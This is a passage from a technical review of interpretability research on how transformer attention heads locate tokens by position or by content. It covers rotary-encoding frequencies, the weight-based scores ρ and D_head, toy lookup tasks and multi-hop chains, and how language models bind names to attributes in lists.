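| Attention stays in place | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Attention follows the text | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.47 | 1 |
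| Attention is always even | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention becomes even | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A head's overall score is a weighted average over many swaps. Swaps count more when the two blocks received very different amounts of attention, because swapping blocks with equal attention can't distinguish a positional head from a content-based one.

If both scores are close to 1, attention was even, but a head that uses both position and content can score 0.86 on both. Cosine similarity also ignores the total amount of attention, so the positional score would still be 1 if both averages fell to a hundredth of their original values.

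### Early and late heads

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads. Each prompt had 256 blocks, each pairing a person's name with a colour, and then asked for one person's colour. The query was the last token before the model's answer. They chose nine evenly spaced blocks, asked about each in turn and swapped these blocks with one another.

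Positional scores were higher in early layers, and symbolic scores were higher in late layers. Across heads, the two scores were negatively correlated. The follow-up describes the same trend from early to late layers in many of the models tested, which also included Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Qwen2 0.5B and 1.5B.

Most heads looked symbolic when the question was about the first name in the list, but positional behaviour became more common as the answer moved towards the end. A head's scores therefore describe its behaviour on a particular kind of prompt.

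The prompt also makes some content-based heads hard to recognise. Its last token is "color", which occurs in all 256 statements. A head that attends to copies of the current token would have one in every block, so it would spread its attention evenly and score highly on both measures. If it also attended slightly more to nearby copies, it would look positional. Heads that match single tokens tend to be in early layers, so this may explain part of the trend.

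### Do positional heads use the fastest frequencies?

Urrutia and colleagues also treated each rotating pair of dimensions in a head as a small head, applied the softmax to that pair's contributions alone and computed both scores. In general, slowly rotating pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. With the fastest pairs, some heads scored highly on both measures, and attention was close to uniform.

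Gemma 2 2B's head L12H0 is an example of how the pairs combine. Most of the length of its key vectors is in the slowest pairs, and some is spread over a wide range of intermediate pairs. The head as a whole has a high symbolic score and a fairly high positional score.

This seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that positional heads in Gemma 7B rely on the fastest pairs. Differences between the models probably don't fully explain the conflict. Both models have 128 pairs with the same rotation frequencies, and Urrutia and colleagues report near-uniform attention at the highest frequencies in the Llama and Qwen families too. Cheng and colleagues found that fast pairs mattered most for positional heads in larger models from all three families. Li also found that heads in Llama 3 8B with stronger previous-token attention had more of their direction-sensitive weight at high frequencies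 (correlation 0.68).

The measures are a more likely cause. Each name–colour statement is about six tokens long, and the fastest pair completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so a block covers almost one full turn and averaging over it hides most of the variation. If a pair's score varies between −1 and 1, its attention weights differ by a factor of about seven from token to token, but the average for a six-token block stays within about 6% of the overall mean. A pair that rotates ten times more slowly covers a tenth of a turn in a block, so its averages can differ from block to block.

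Most heads in Gemma 7B also have short query and key vectors in the fastest pairs. On its own, such a pair gives nearly uniform attention, so both of its scores would be close to 1. The two studies' findings are consistent, because a frequency that most heads barely use can still be essential to a few.

The scores also depend on the task. The token just before the query is outside the list of names, so a perfect previous-token head would give the list almost no attention. Its block scores would then depend on how it spread that small amount of attention across the list. Neighbouring test blocks are about 190 tokens apart, and distinguishing positions that far apart needs slower rotations than picking out the previous token. *AdaRoPE* (2026) found, in a simplified retrieval problem, that the useful frequencies depend on the width of the window that contains the target.

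The follow-up by Urrutia and colleagues supports this explanation. They swapped single tokens instead of blocks, in sequences of only 17 tokens. In a model trained to jump back a stated number of tokens, the second layer used an average frequency of about 0.8 radians per token, close to the highest available. Neither group has reported the most direct test, which would be to apply single-token swaps to the previous-token head in Gemma 7B.

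### A score from the weights alone

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a number called ρ that requires no text. With rotary encoding, the matrix that compares two tokens depends on the distance Δ between them:

M(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K

R(Δ) is the rotation for that distance, and at distance zero M(0) is the ordinary product W_Qᵀ W_K. ρ measures how far the matrix moves from M(0), averaged over a set D of distances:

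ρ = (1/|D|) Σ_(Δ in D) ‖M(Δ) − M(0)‖² / ‖M(0)‖²

The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The distances double from 1 up to the context length (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) because rotation frequencies are also spaced by a constant ratio.

In a simple example, a head has one rotary pair, and its query and key weights have the same two rows, which are perpendicular and equal in length. Each term is then 2 − 2cos(θΔ). With distances up to 4,096, ρ is about 1.9 if the pair turns by 1 radian per token and about 0.017 if it turns by 0.0001 radians.

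If ρ is zero, the score between two given vectors is the same at every distance in D. A high ρ does not guarantee that the head uses position, because the norm treats all directions in the residual stream alike. If real tokens rarely produce vectors in the directions that the rotation affects, the head may ignore position despite its high ρ. ρ also includes changes that shift all scores in a row by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Bento therefore describes ρ as a measure of a head's capacity to use position, not of how much it does so.

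A low ρ does not rule out positional behaviour either, because the guarantee takes the vectors as given, and earlier layers can already have written position information into them. GPT-2's heads have no rotation, so this formula would give ρ = 0 for all of them, including L4H11.

Induction heads provide a test of ρ because they have to match content at any distance. Bento measured each head's induction score on repeated random sequences and compared it with ρ in four rotary models. The last column gives the range of the ρ ranking that contains the ten strongest induction heads.

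| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction | Ten strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

Induction heads thus tend to have weights that change little with distance. In Mistral 7B, the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ number about 300, so a low ρ narrows the search for induction heads but does not identify them. Part of the correlation could also come from depth, because induction heads do not occur in the first layer and early heads are often positional. Bento did not test whether heads with a high ρ attend by position.

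In another experiment, Bento used ρ to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that slows rotary encoding so that a model can handle longer texts. YaRN normally changes every head, but Bento applied it only to the half of Mistral 7B's heads with the highest ρ, with settings for a fourfold context extension, and measured perplexity.

| Method | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 7.63 | 5.44 |
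| YaRN in all heads | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| YaRN in the high-ρ half | 12.92 | 130.34 |

The selective version did less damage, but both versions were far worse than the unmodified model. The model could already handle both lengths, so the test does not show that the method extends the context. Changing any half of the heads could also do less harm than changing all of them. Testing a random half, or the low-ρ half, would show whether ρ made the difference.

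### How the encoding scheme shapes the weights

Li also works from the weights but uses the eigenvalues of M = W_Qᵀ W_K. If M is symmetric, all its eigenvalues λ are real numbers. If it rotates vectors, some are complex, with an imaginary part Im λ. Li measures how rotational a head is by

D_head = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|

D_head is 0 for a symmetric matrix and |sin φ| for a rotation by the angle φ in a plane. In the simplest rotary previous-token head, each query is the key turned back by one step, so M contains a one-step rotation. For a pair of dimensions that turns by 1 radian per token, D_head is |sin 1| ≈ 0.84. For a current-token head, whose queries and keys point the same way, D_head is 0.

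Li ranked each model's heads by D_head. The median rank of the five strongest previous-token heads was between the 14th and 26th percentiles in the four models without rotary encoding, and between the 79th and 89th in the three with it. The two groups would separate this completely by chance once in 35 tries, the strongest result possible with seven models.

Previous-token heads rank high because most other heads lost their rotational structure during training, not because training made them unusually rotational. Random weights give a D_head of about 0.61. After training, the strongest previous-token heads in the rotary models were still close to that value, while the median for all heads had fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45.

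To test whether heads depend on this structure, Li removed the part of the rotary score that distinguishes a token before the query from one equally far after it. In each rotary model, changing one of the two strongest previous-token heads in this way affected induction the most. In Pythia 410M, changing head L5H2 raised the loss on an induction task from 0.52 to 2.24. For at least 92% of heads in each model, the change in loss was less than 0.01. Changing other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, perhaps because several heads do the same job.

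Li also examined two Pythia models at 22 training checkpoints. The head that would become the main previous-token head gave the previous token 37% of its attention at step 512 and 95% at step 1,000. Its rotational signature appeared over the same interval, and before that, the weights did not reliably predict which head it would be.

Li trained two-layer models while penalising one kind of structure at a time, and recorded when they learned an induction task. The results showed that the usual structure is not essential.

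| Position encoding | Constraint | Steps to learn the task |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | None | 600 |
| Learned vectors | M must be symmetric | 1,740 |
| Rotary | None | 940 |
| Rotary | M must be symmetric | about 1,560 |
| Rotary | No before–after part in the rotary score | about 1,300 |

Every model eventually learned the task. Li concludes that the encoding scheme determines which solution training finds most easily, and that the spectrum reflects that solution. But the small models do not fully match the large ones. With learned position vectors, forcing M to be symmetric delayed learning the most, yet the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 and similar models have fairly symmetric matrices. Li suggests that the symmetric solution is harder to find and that large models reach it because they train on much more data.

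### What each kind of score can miss

A score based on M alone can miss a positional head. M gives the attention score at distance zero, where the part of the rotation that distinguishes before from after disappears. In Li's rotary models with a symmetric M, D_head was close to zero, but the previous-token heads favoured the same positions as those in the unconstrained models. ρ includes the rotation, so it can detect a current-token head that D_head would miss. Like D_head, *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) relies on M. It classifies a head as retrieving content if a few directions dominate M, and as attending to the sink and recent tokens if none do.

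Scores based on behaviour depend on whether the text contains anything a head responds to. The name–colour prompts contain no apostrophes, so Gemma 7B's apostrophe head would attend to the start token throughout, and the swaps would not show how it responds to content.

The choice of inputs and criteria can also change a head's label. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classified heads by their attention on an induction task and found that 77–87% of heads received the same label across different input samples. The main criterion for induction was attention to the earlier copy of the current token. Using attention to the token that should come next instead left the labels of 86.9% of heads unchanged.

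Neither kind of score measures a head's effect on the model's predictions. In GPT-2, Li made each head's M symmetric, one head at a time, by removing its antisymmetric part. For the induction head L5H1, this raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77, but no spectral measure predicted which heads depended on the antisymmetric part.

An intervention on a single head can separate content from position more directly. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) studies L14H1, a head that helps a model predict closing brackets. Only 64 of the head's 256 query and key dimensions rotate. The matching opening bracket received the most attention in 17.6% of cases when the attention score used all the dimensions, 15.3% when it used only the unrotated ones, and 0.04% when it used only the rotated ones.

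The study also replaced the key at the matching bracket with the key of a different type of bracket at the same position in another text. This is the comparison between a_jj and a_kj in the definition of positional behaviour. The swap would not have changed a purely positional head's attention, but average attention to the bracket fell from 18.3% to 6.3%. The remaining attention could reflect position or features that all opening brackets share.

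## Models trained to look up a token by its position

Whether a head counts as positional or symbolic depends partly on the text used to test it. To control for this, researchers can train models on tasks where only position, or only content, determines the answer, and then examine what the heads learned.

### The index task and its content-based twin

Urrutia and colleagues designed two lookup tasks for a transformer with one layer and one head. In the index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number j, and the model must return the symbol at position j. Counting from 0, the answer to "k t b m 2" is b. In the retrieval task, each symbol in the list is paired with a number, and the model must return the pair that contains the final symbol. The answer to "k4 t1 b7 t" is t1.

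A purely symbolic head cannot solve the index task. Each token keeps its score when the list is reordered, so the weighted average stays the same. For example, the head gives the same output for "k t b m 2" and "k b t m 2", although the correct answers are b and t. The proof holds for any way of adding position to the scores.

A purely positional head has the opposite problem with retrieval. Suppose its attention peaks at t1, the right answer. If t1 and b7 swap positions, its attention still peaks at the same position, so the head returns b7.

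This second proof assumes that the answer comes directly from the head's weighted average. Urrutia and colleagues also give a counterexample with an MLP after the head. For a three-token input, the head always gives the positions weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Each weight identifies its position, so the MLP can reconstruct the list from the average and do the matching itself. They call this solution artificial, but it shows that a positional attention pattern does not determine what the whole layer computes.

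### Solving the index task with one angle

For a list of fixed length, a head with a single rotary pair can solve the index task:

1. Every symbol has the same key.
2. The number j sets the angle of the query, so that after rotary encoding the query lines up with the key at position j.
3. The score of position i is cos(θ(j − i)), which is highest at i = j.

Gemma 7B's previous-token head uses the same principle with a fixed turn of one step.

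If θ is at most 2π/n for a list of n symbols, the list covers no more than one full turn, and only position j gets the top score. If θ is larger, positions about one turn away from j score nearly as high, as happens in a previous-token head with a single fast pair.

The written construction uses θ = π/n and scores between −1 and 1. With 32 symbols, the target's neighbours score only 0.005 less than the target, so a wrong symbol that occurs twice nearby can receive more attention than the right one. Increasing the magnitude of the query and key vectors solves this by widening every gap between scores.

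Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single rotation frequency on inputs of 32 tokens plus a query, trying ten angles from no rotation to one full turn over the input. The slowest rotations did not suit the index task, and the faster ones did not suit retrieval. In the index models, the keys all pointed in a single direction, while the direction of each query depended on the position to be looked up, as in the construction. One rotary plane of Gemma 2 2B's head L12H0 shows a similar pattern on a list of names and colours, although the head as a whole behaves more symbolically.

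In the retrieval problem from *AdaRoPE*, a one-head model is trained to detect whether a special token lies inside a fixed window. The model uses slower rotations for wider windows. For a window of 32 tokens, a head with four rotary pairs relied mainly on its second-fastest pair. With the usual base of 10,000, this pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, so each positive stretch of its cosine is about 31 tokens long, close to the window's width.

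### Why accuracy can be U-shaped

When the rotation is too slow for the index task, accuracy falls most for targets in the middle of the list. The scores near the target are then almost equal, so neighbouring symbols receive a large share of the attention. A target in the middle loses more attention than one at the end because it has neighbours on both sides.

Suppose a symbol scores 0.5 less than the target if it is one place away, 2 less at two places and 4.5 less at three, which is roughly how a cosine falls near its peak. A target in the middle of a long list then gets 40% of the attention, while one at the end gets 57%. Urrutia and colleagues prove that, in their construction, the target's attention weight follows a U shape as its position changes. The trained models' accuracy had the same shape, though the proof covers only attention.

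They found that when the rotation is too fast, retrieval accuracy follows an inverted U across the list, with its peak in the middle. The rotation disturbs the match between a query and its key by an amount that depends on distance, so the best compromise is a query that matches exactly in the middle of the list and has the largest errors at the ends. Their proof covers a simplified task with only two kinds of token.

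Urrutia and colleagues compare the U shape with "lost in the middle", the tendency of large language models to miss information in the middle of a long prompt. The comparison is doubtful because the "lost in the middle" tests require retrieval by content, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Position Curse*, and the one-layer models produced an inverted U on the content task.

### Tasks that need both content and position

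If a symbol occurs twice and the model must return the pair from its last occurrence, a purely positional or purely symbolic head is not enough. A head with two rotary pairs can do it, using one that does not rotate to match the symbol and one that turns slowly to give later positions slightly higher scores. The positional effect has to stay smaller than the gap between a match and a mismatch, as in Mahajne and Moldwin's even-number model. In training, models with a single frequency failed at this task, but models with an unrotated pair and a slow one succeeded.

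A harder task, which combines content and position, is to find the character at a given offset from a named one. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' own encoding reached 95% accuracy on this task, while rotary encoding reached 11%. Rotating only half of the dimensions raised accuracy to 29%, and using ALiBi's distance penalty in half of the heads gave 27%. Learned position vectors reached 10%. Sinusoidal vectors reached 1.9%, no better than guessing among the 52 upper- and lower-case letters.

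These models had eight layers and were trained on a million examples. The results show which solutions the models learn from that much data, but each encoding may allow others.

### Chains of hops

In a follow-up from May 2026, the same group extended the two tasks to chains of up to four lookups, or hops. In the number version, each number gives how many places to step back. In the input "k t b m 3 1 2", the final 2 leads back to the 3, which leads back to the answer, t. In the letter version, the second character of each token matches the first character of the next token in the chain. In "k1 t4 m7 at da", the last token leads to "at", which leads to "t4".

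The group trained one model with 12 layers and one head per layer on each version. Each model had 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens for training and testing, split equally among one, two, three and four hops. Only the final answer counted towards the training loss.

For the number task, the group constructed a head that makes one hop:

1. All tokens have the same key, as in the index task.
2. A number m turns its query back by m steps, so the score peaks m places before it.
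3. If the token there is a letter, the head copies it. If it is another number, its value vector is zero and the head copies nothing.

Applying this operation in successive layers would resolve a chain from its far end. In the example, the first application puts t at the position of the 3. The final 2 also points to that position, but the position still holds a number when the first application reads it. The second application retrieves t from there. A chain of four hops would need four applications.

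The group compared the trained model with this construction by plotting the model's second-layer queries and keys in the plane of one rotation frequency. The keys were closely aligned, and the queries were rotated by angles that encoded the number of steps. This is good evidence that the layer learned the geometry of the construction. But each head has 64 rotary pairs, and a plot of one pair does not show how much the other 63 contribute.

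Accuracy rose hop by hop during training, and purely positional heads appeared as it rose. A stricter threshold for calling a head pure shifted the curve slightly without changing its shape. With only one model per task, this correlation does not prove that the heads caused the improvement.

The number task needed both positional and symbolic heads, whereas the letter task needed only symbolic ones, and the models' average frequencies differed accordingly. In the number model, the average was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers, 0.27 in the fifth, and near 0.005 in the last seven. In the letter model, it was about 0.01 or less in every layer after the first. Since the number task took at most four hops, the four high-frequency layers suggest that the model used one layer per hop, but the group notes that models sometimes learn to make more than one hop in a layer.

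### Why longer lists are harder for a positional head

The group uses the term discrepancy for the gap between a head's highest score and its second-highest. For the one-hop positional construction, with one frequency and vectors of length 1, they give this limit for an input of n tokens:

discrepancy ≤ 2π²/n²

The limit is about 0.077 for 16 tokens and 0.002 for 100. To give the target a lead of 10, the scores would need a scale of at least 130 for 16 tokens and about 5,000 for 100.

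The argument is that if a circle is divided into n equal arcs, two of the n + 1 angles 0, θ, 2θ, ..., nθ must fall in the same arc. If those two angles are k steps apart, a rotation of k steps comes within 2π/n of a whole number of turns, so a token k steps from the target scores almost as high as the target. This requires the input to contain a token at that distance, which it may not if the target is in the middle. In that case, the same argument gives a limit about four times higher, which still shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the input length.

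The group's example uses a frequency of 0.8 radians per token. At that frequency, a token eight places from the target scores only 0.007 less than the target, so the trained model probably uses other frequencies to separate such tokens. The limit does not apply directly to a head that combines many pairs.

For the letter task, the construction spaces the letters evenly around a circle, ω radians apart. A rotation of θ per token shifts them by up to nθ over an input of n tokens, and the discrepancy is at most 1 − cos(ω − nθ). With eight letters and θ = 0.0027, this bound is 0.26 for 16 tokens and 0.13 for 100. Without rotation, the bound would be 0.29 at every length. The softmax still spreads attention over more tokens as the input grows, but this affects both kinds of head.

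### Testing the trained models on longer inputs

The group then added symbols before the part of the input that contained the answer. The models could ignore these symbols, and the number of steps to the answer did not change. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, about 53 times the training length. The number model barely generalised.

This matches the predicted order but not the predicted lengths. With the values above, the letter construction's discrepancy reaches zero at about 290 tokens, but the trained model still worked at 850. The model must have matched letters in a way that rotation disturbs less, perhaps by using even slower pairs.

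Earlier experiments found the same contrast in models pretrained on ordinary text. Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, fine-tuned models to read a string of bits and then write, for each bit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. To write the next answer, a model needs its previous answer and the next unread bit, which it has to find by position. Models trained on strings of 10 to 20 bits failed on longer ones. An attribution map for a 40-bit string showed the model losing track of the right bit immediately after the 20th answer.

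When Ebrahimi and colleagues put a random marker word before each bit and repeated it before the corresponding answer, the model generalised perfectly to 60 bits. It could now find each bit by matching markers. Using one marker everywhere, or different markers for the bits and the answers, did not work.

Markers did not help a model trained from scratch. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a model must find the matching marker and then move to the bit beside it, and that it gets the ability to do this second, local step from pretraining on text. If so, markers replace only the long-range part of the positional lookup, and the model still needs heads that can find a neighbouring token.

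### Large language models without reasoning

The May 2026 follow-up also tested three commercial models on one-hop versions of both tasks, with instructions and worked examples in the prompt. The models had to answer with a single token and without reasoning. The table gives their average accuracy over five runs.

| List length | GPT-5.4, number | GPT-5.4, letter | GPT-5.5, number | GPT-5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
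|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

At length 32, all three models scored below 0.5 on the number task and about 0.88 or higher on the letter task. Nobody examined the models' internal activations, so a positional head with a shrinking discrepancy is only one possible explanation of these results. Unlike the head in the construction, the models also answer from a later token than the one that gives the distance, because the prompt continues after the final number.

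The comparison has two other weaknesses. The group kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16 but set no such requirement for the number task, so part of the gap comes from this selection. Longer lists also allow more steps, whereas the test of the small models kept the distance fixed. The sharp fall on the number task may therefore reflect difficulty with long counts as well as long inputs.

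### Does reasoning close the gap?

The number task requires counting back from the end of the list, which seems to be harder than counting from the start. Zhang and colleagues asked models for the nth item from either end of short lists. On lists of 20 letters, without reasoning, Qwen3.5 9B found 84% of items counted from the start but only 16% of those counted from the end. The direction also mattered for commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list wrong 27% of the time.

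Reasoning helps larger models. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B's average accuracy across four kinds of position question rose from 63% to 94%. Most of the gain was on questions that require counting backwards, where errors were still frequent. The 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3.5 hardly improved. Reasoning lets a model write a number beside each item, which would turn the positional lookup into a content match, much as the marker words do.

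After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B on position questions, its accuracy at evaluating Python expressions that count back from the end of a list rose from 17% to 71%. They had kept this format out of the training data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that counting backwards is hard partly because rotary encoding never adds position information to the residual stream, which would make it difficult to subtract one position from another. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Dong and colleagues found, by averaging over texts, that rotary models do build up position information in the residual stream.

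*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, counted repeated items exactly up to a length of 317, apart from a few slips, and failed soon after that. But accurate counting does not guarantee accurate lookup. Qwen3.5 9B counted the items in Zhang and colleagues' lists without error, yet it usually failed to find an item by its place from the end.

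## How language models find an item by its order in a list

Suppose a prompt contains the statements "Ann likes tea, Bob likes milk and Cara likes juice", followed by the question "What does Bob like?" A model can retrieve the drink stated alongside the name "Bob". It can also identify Bob's pair as the second and retrieve the second drink. Position here means a pair's place in the list, which stays the same even if a long aside before the pair changes its token indices. Neither position vectors nor rotary encoding therefore supplies it directly.

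### How a model ties a name to an attribute

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models track which items in a prompt belong together. Most of their experiments used Llama 30B and prompts stating that two people live in the capitals of two countries. They proposed that the model adds matching labels, called binding IDs, to the vectors of a name and its country, and answers a question about a person by finding the country whose label matches that person's.

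They tested this by swapping the two countries' labels. They estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's. The model then gave each person the other's country, and its accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' labels as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

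Llama uses rotary encoding, so Feng and Steinhardt could also rotate the stored activations as if the two names had swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed. The lookup therefore seems to match labels in the residual stream rather than measure distances between tokens. A head that works this way matches queries to keys by content, even if the label it matches records order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that a few directions in the activations encode the order of the pairs, and that changing the activations along these directions changes which attribute the model picks.

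Feng and Steinhardt used lists of only two or three pairs. They suggested that certain attention heads compare the labels but did not identify any such heads.

### Three routes to the answer

With longer lists, order alone no longer explains the answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three kinds of information that can lead a model to the right item:

- Order (their "positional mechanism"): the question concerns the second group, so the model retrieves the item from the second group.
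- The matching word ("lexical"): the question names Ann, so the model retrieves the item stated with Ann.
- A direct pointer ("reflexive"): earlier layers have already identified which item is the answer, and later layers use a pointer to that item to retrieve it.

The pointer is useful because the causal mask keeps information about later tokens out of a token's vector. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", so if the question is who loves tea, a search for a token marked with "tea" will not find "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that a pointer starts at "Tim", moves to the "tea" in the same sentence, then to the "tea" in the question, and finally to the end of the prompt. From there, the model can attend back to "Tim".

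On an ordinary question all three routes lead to the same item. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
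| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the counterfactual prompt and saved the residual-stream vector at the last token, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They then put this vector in the same place in a run on the original prompt. The later layers still had access to the original list, but the patched vector now determined what they looked for:

- If they use order, they look for the second group and answer "jam".
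- If they use the matching word, they look for Ann's item and answer "ale".
- If they use the pointer, they look for "pie" and answer "pie".
- If the patch has no effect, they answer "tea".

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the patched vector might already contain the answer itself, not just a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", which does not occur in the original list. The model did not answer "cod", which is the expected result if the vector held a pointer to a word missing from the list. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so the earlier result was not because the model can only answer with words from the list.

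### The ends and the middle of the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The study had ten tasks. All nine models did two of them, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and two of the models did all ten. The lists had 3 to 20 groups, with two or three items in each.

In lists of 20 groups, order almost entirely determined the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, the model gave the item predicted by order only about 20% of the time. This figure understates the influence of order, because many answers that matched none of the three predictions came from groups close to the one that order indicated, which suggests the order signal was present but too imprecise to pick out one group. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the test in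 Gemma 2 2B and also found that order predicted answers well at the ends but much less well in the middle.

The models compensated for this imprecision by using the other two routes. When the requested item came first in its group, they relied mainly on the pointer. When it came last, they relied mainly on the matching word, which the item's vector can contain.

Longer lists also contain more tokens, which could have caused the blur. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by padding shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list. The results changed little, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, Gemma 2 2B had almost no usable order information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the matching word had less influence too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why models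 miss information in the middle of long prompts. The U-shaped accuracy of the one-layer index models had a different cause, a rotation that was too slow.

### Combining the routes in one formula

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the model's output score for the item in each group i:

Y_i = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] 1(i = i_R)

Here i_P is the group indicated by order, i_L is the group indicated by the matching word, and i_R is the group indicated by the pointer. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group.

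An invented example shows how a precise signal can correct an imprecise one. Suppose the order term has a peak of 6 and a standard deviation of two places in a list of 20. After a softmax, a target in the middle gets about 44% of the probability, and each of its neighbours gets 22%. If the matching word adds 3 to the target's score, the target's probability rises to 94%.

To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched Gemma 2 2B 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R and averaged the resulting probabilities. The table compares predictions with these averages on held-out combinations. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical. Each figure is the mean across requests about the first, second and third item in a group.

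| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 |
| All three, but order indicates only one group | 0.85 |
| Order as a bell curve, without the other terms | 0.76 |
| Matching word and pointer, without order | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Order alone, indicating only one group | 0.44 |

Only part of the rise from 0.44 to 0.95 comes from the two extra routes, because letting the order signal spread over several groups already raises the score to 0.76. For 20 groups, the full formula has 44 adjustable parameters, and the held-out combinations use the same 20 places as the training combinations. The result therefore shows that the three terms combine in a regular way in this task, but it does not show that the formula would predict answers to individual prompts.

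### From patched vectors to attention heads

Patching the last token's vector changes the queries of every later head at that token, so the experiment shows that the vector contains enough information to redirect the lookup. It doesn't show which heads perform the lookup, or which parts of their query and key weights match. One head might use both order and words, or different heads might each use one. The block swaps on name–colour prompts measure each head's attention but not the information that determines it.

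When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the queried word in layers 11–16 of Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. When they also blocked attention to the token after that word, accuracy fell to 8%. Much of the information for the lookup therefore reaches the last token through the question. The test blocks all heads in a layer at once, so it can't identify which heads carry that information.

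An earlier study did identify heads. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama 7B lists of seven boxes and asked what one of them contained. They traced the lookup through four groups of heads:

1. At the first mention of the box, heads collect information about its statement.
2. At the mention of the box in the question, other heads pick up this information.
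3. At the last token, a third group copies it there.
4. A fourth group uses it in its queries and attends to the right object.

These 72 heads alone reached 66% accuracy, the same as the full model, compared with 14% for guessing. Further patching indicated that the heads pass on the queried box's position in the list, not its name or contents.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe the last step in terms of queries and keys. One copy of an order label, at the answer's token, forms the key, and another copy, at the last token, forms the query. In Llama 3 70B, they patched the last token's vector from a story whose correct answer was tea into a second story whose correct answer was coffee. In layers 34–52, the patch made the model answer "beer", the drink in the second story at the place indicated by the first story's question.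 Patches after layer 56 produced "tea", because the vector by then contained the retrieved answer.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for these labels inside individual heads. They selected nine heads in Llama 3.1 8B that often attended to the correct box in a list of nine. For each head, they averaged the matrix q kᵀ over boxes whose place matched the question, and did the same for boxes whose place did not. The difference between the averages,

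ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

reveals the directions in which queries and keys match by order. A similar comparison isolates matching by word. Order typically took up only two or three dimensions of a head, and words nine or ten.

Swapping the order part of the correct box's key with that of another box moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping the word part also moved some, and swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. This is direct evidence that single heads combine the two routes. The evidence is incomplete because part of the attention scores remained unexplained, the method finds only features that researchers define in advance, and the swaps were tested only for their effect on attention, not on the model's answers.

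### Recall through induction heads

A model can also reproduce a list in order without representing any item's position in it. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 small and medium architectures from scratch. They gave each model 500 common tokens in random order, repeated the middle token, and measured the probability of every listed token as the next output. During training, the probability of the token that had followed the repeated token rose about tenfold.

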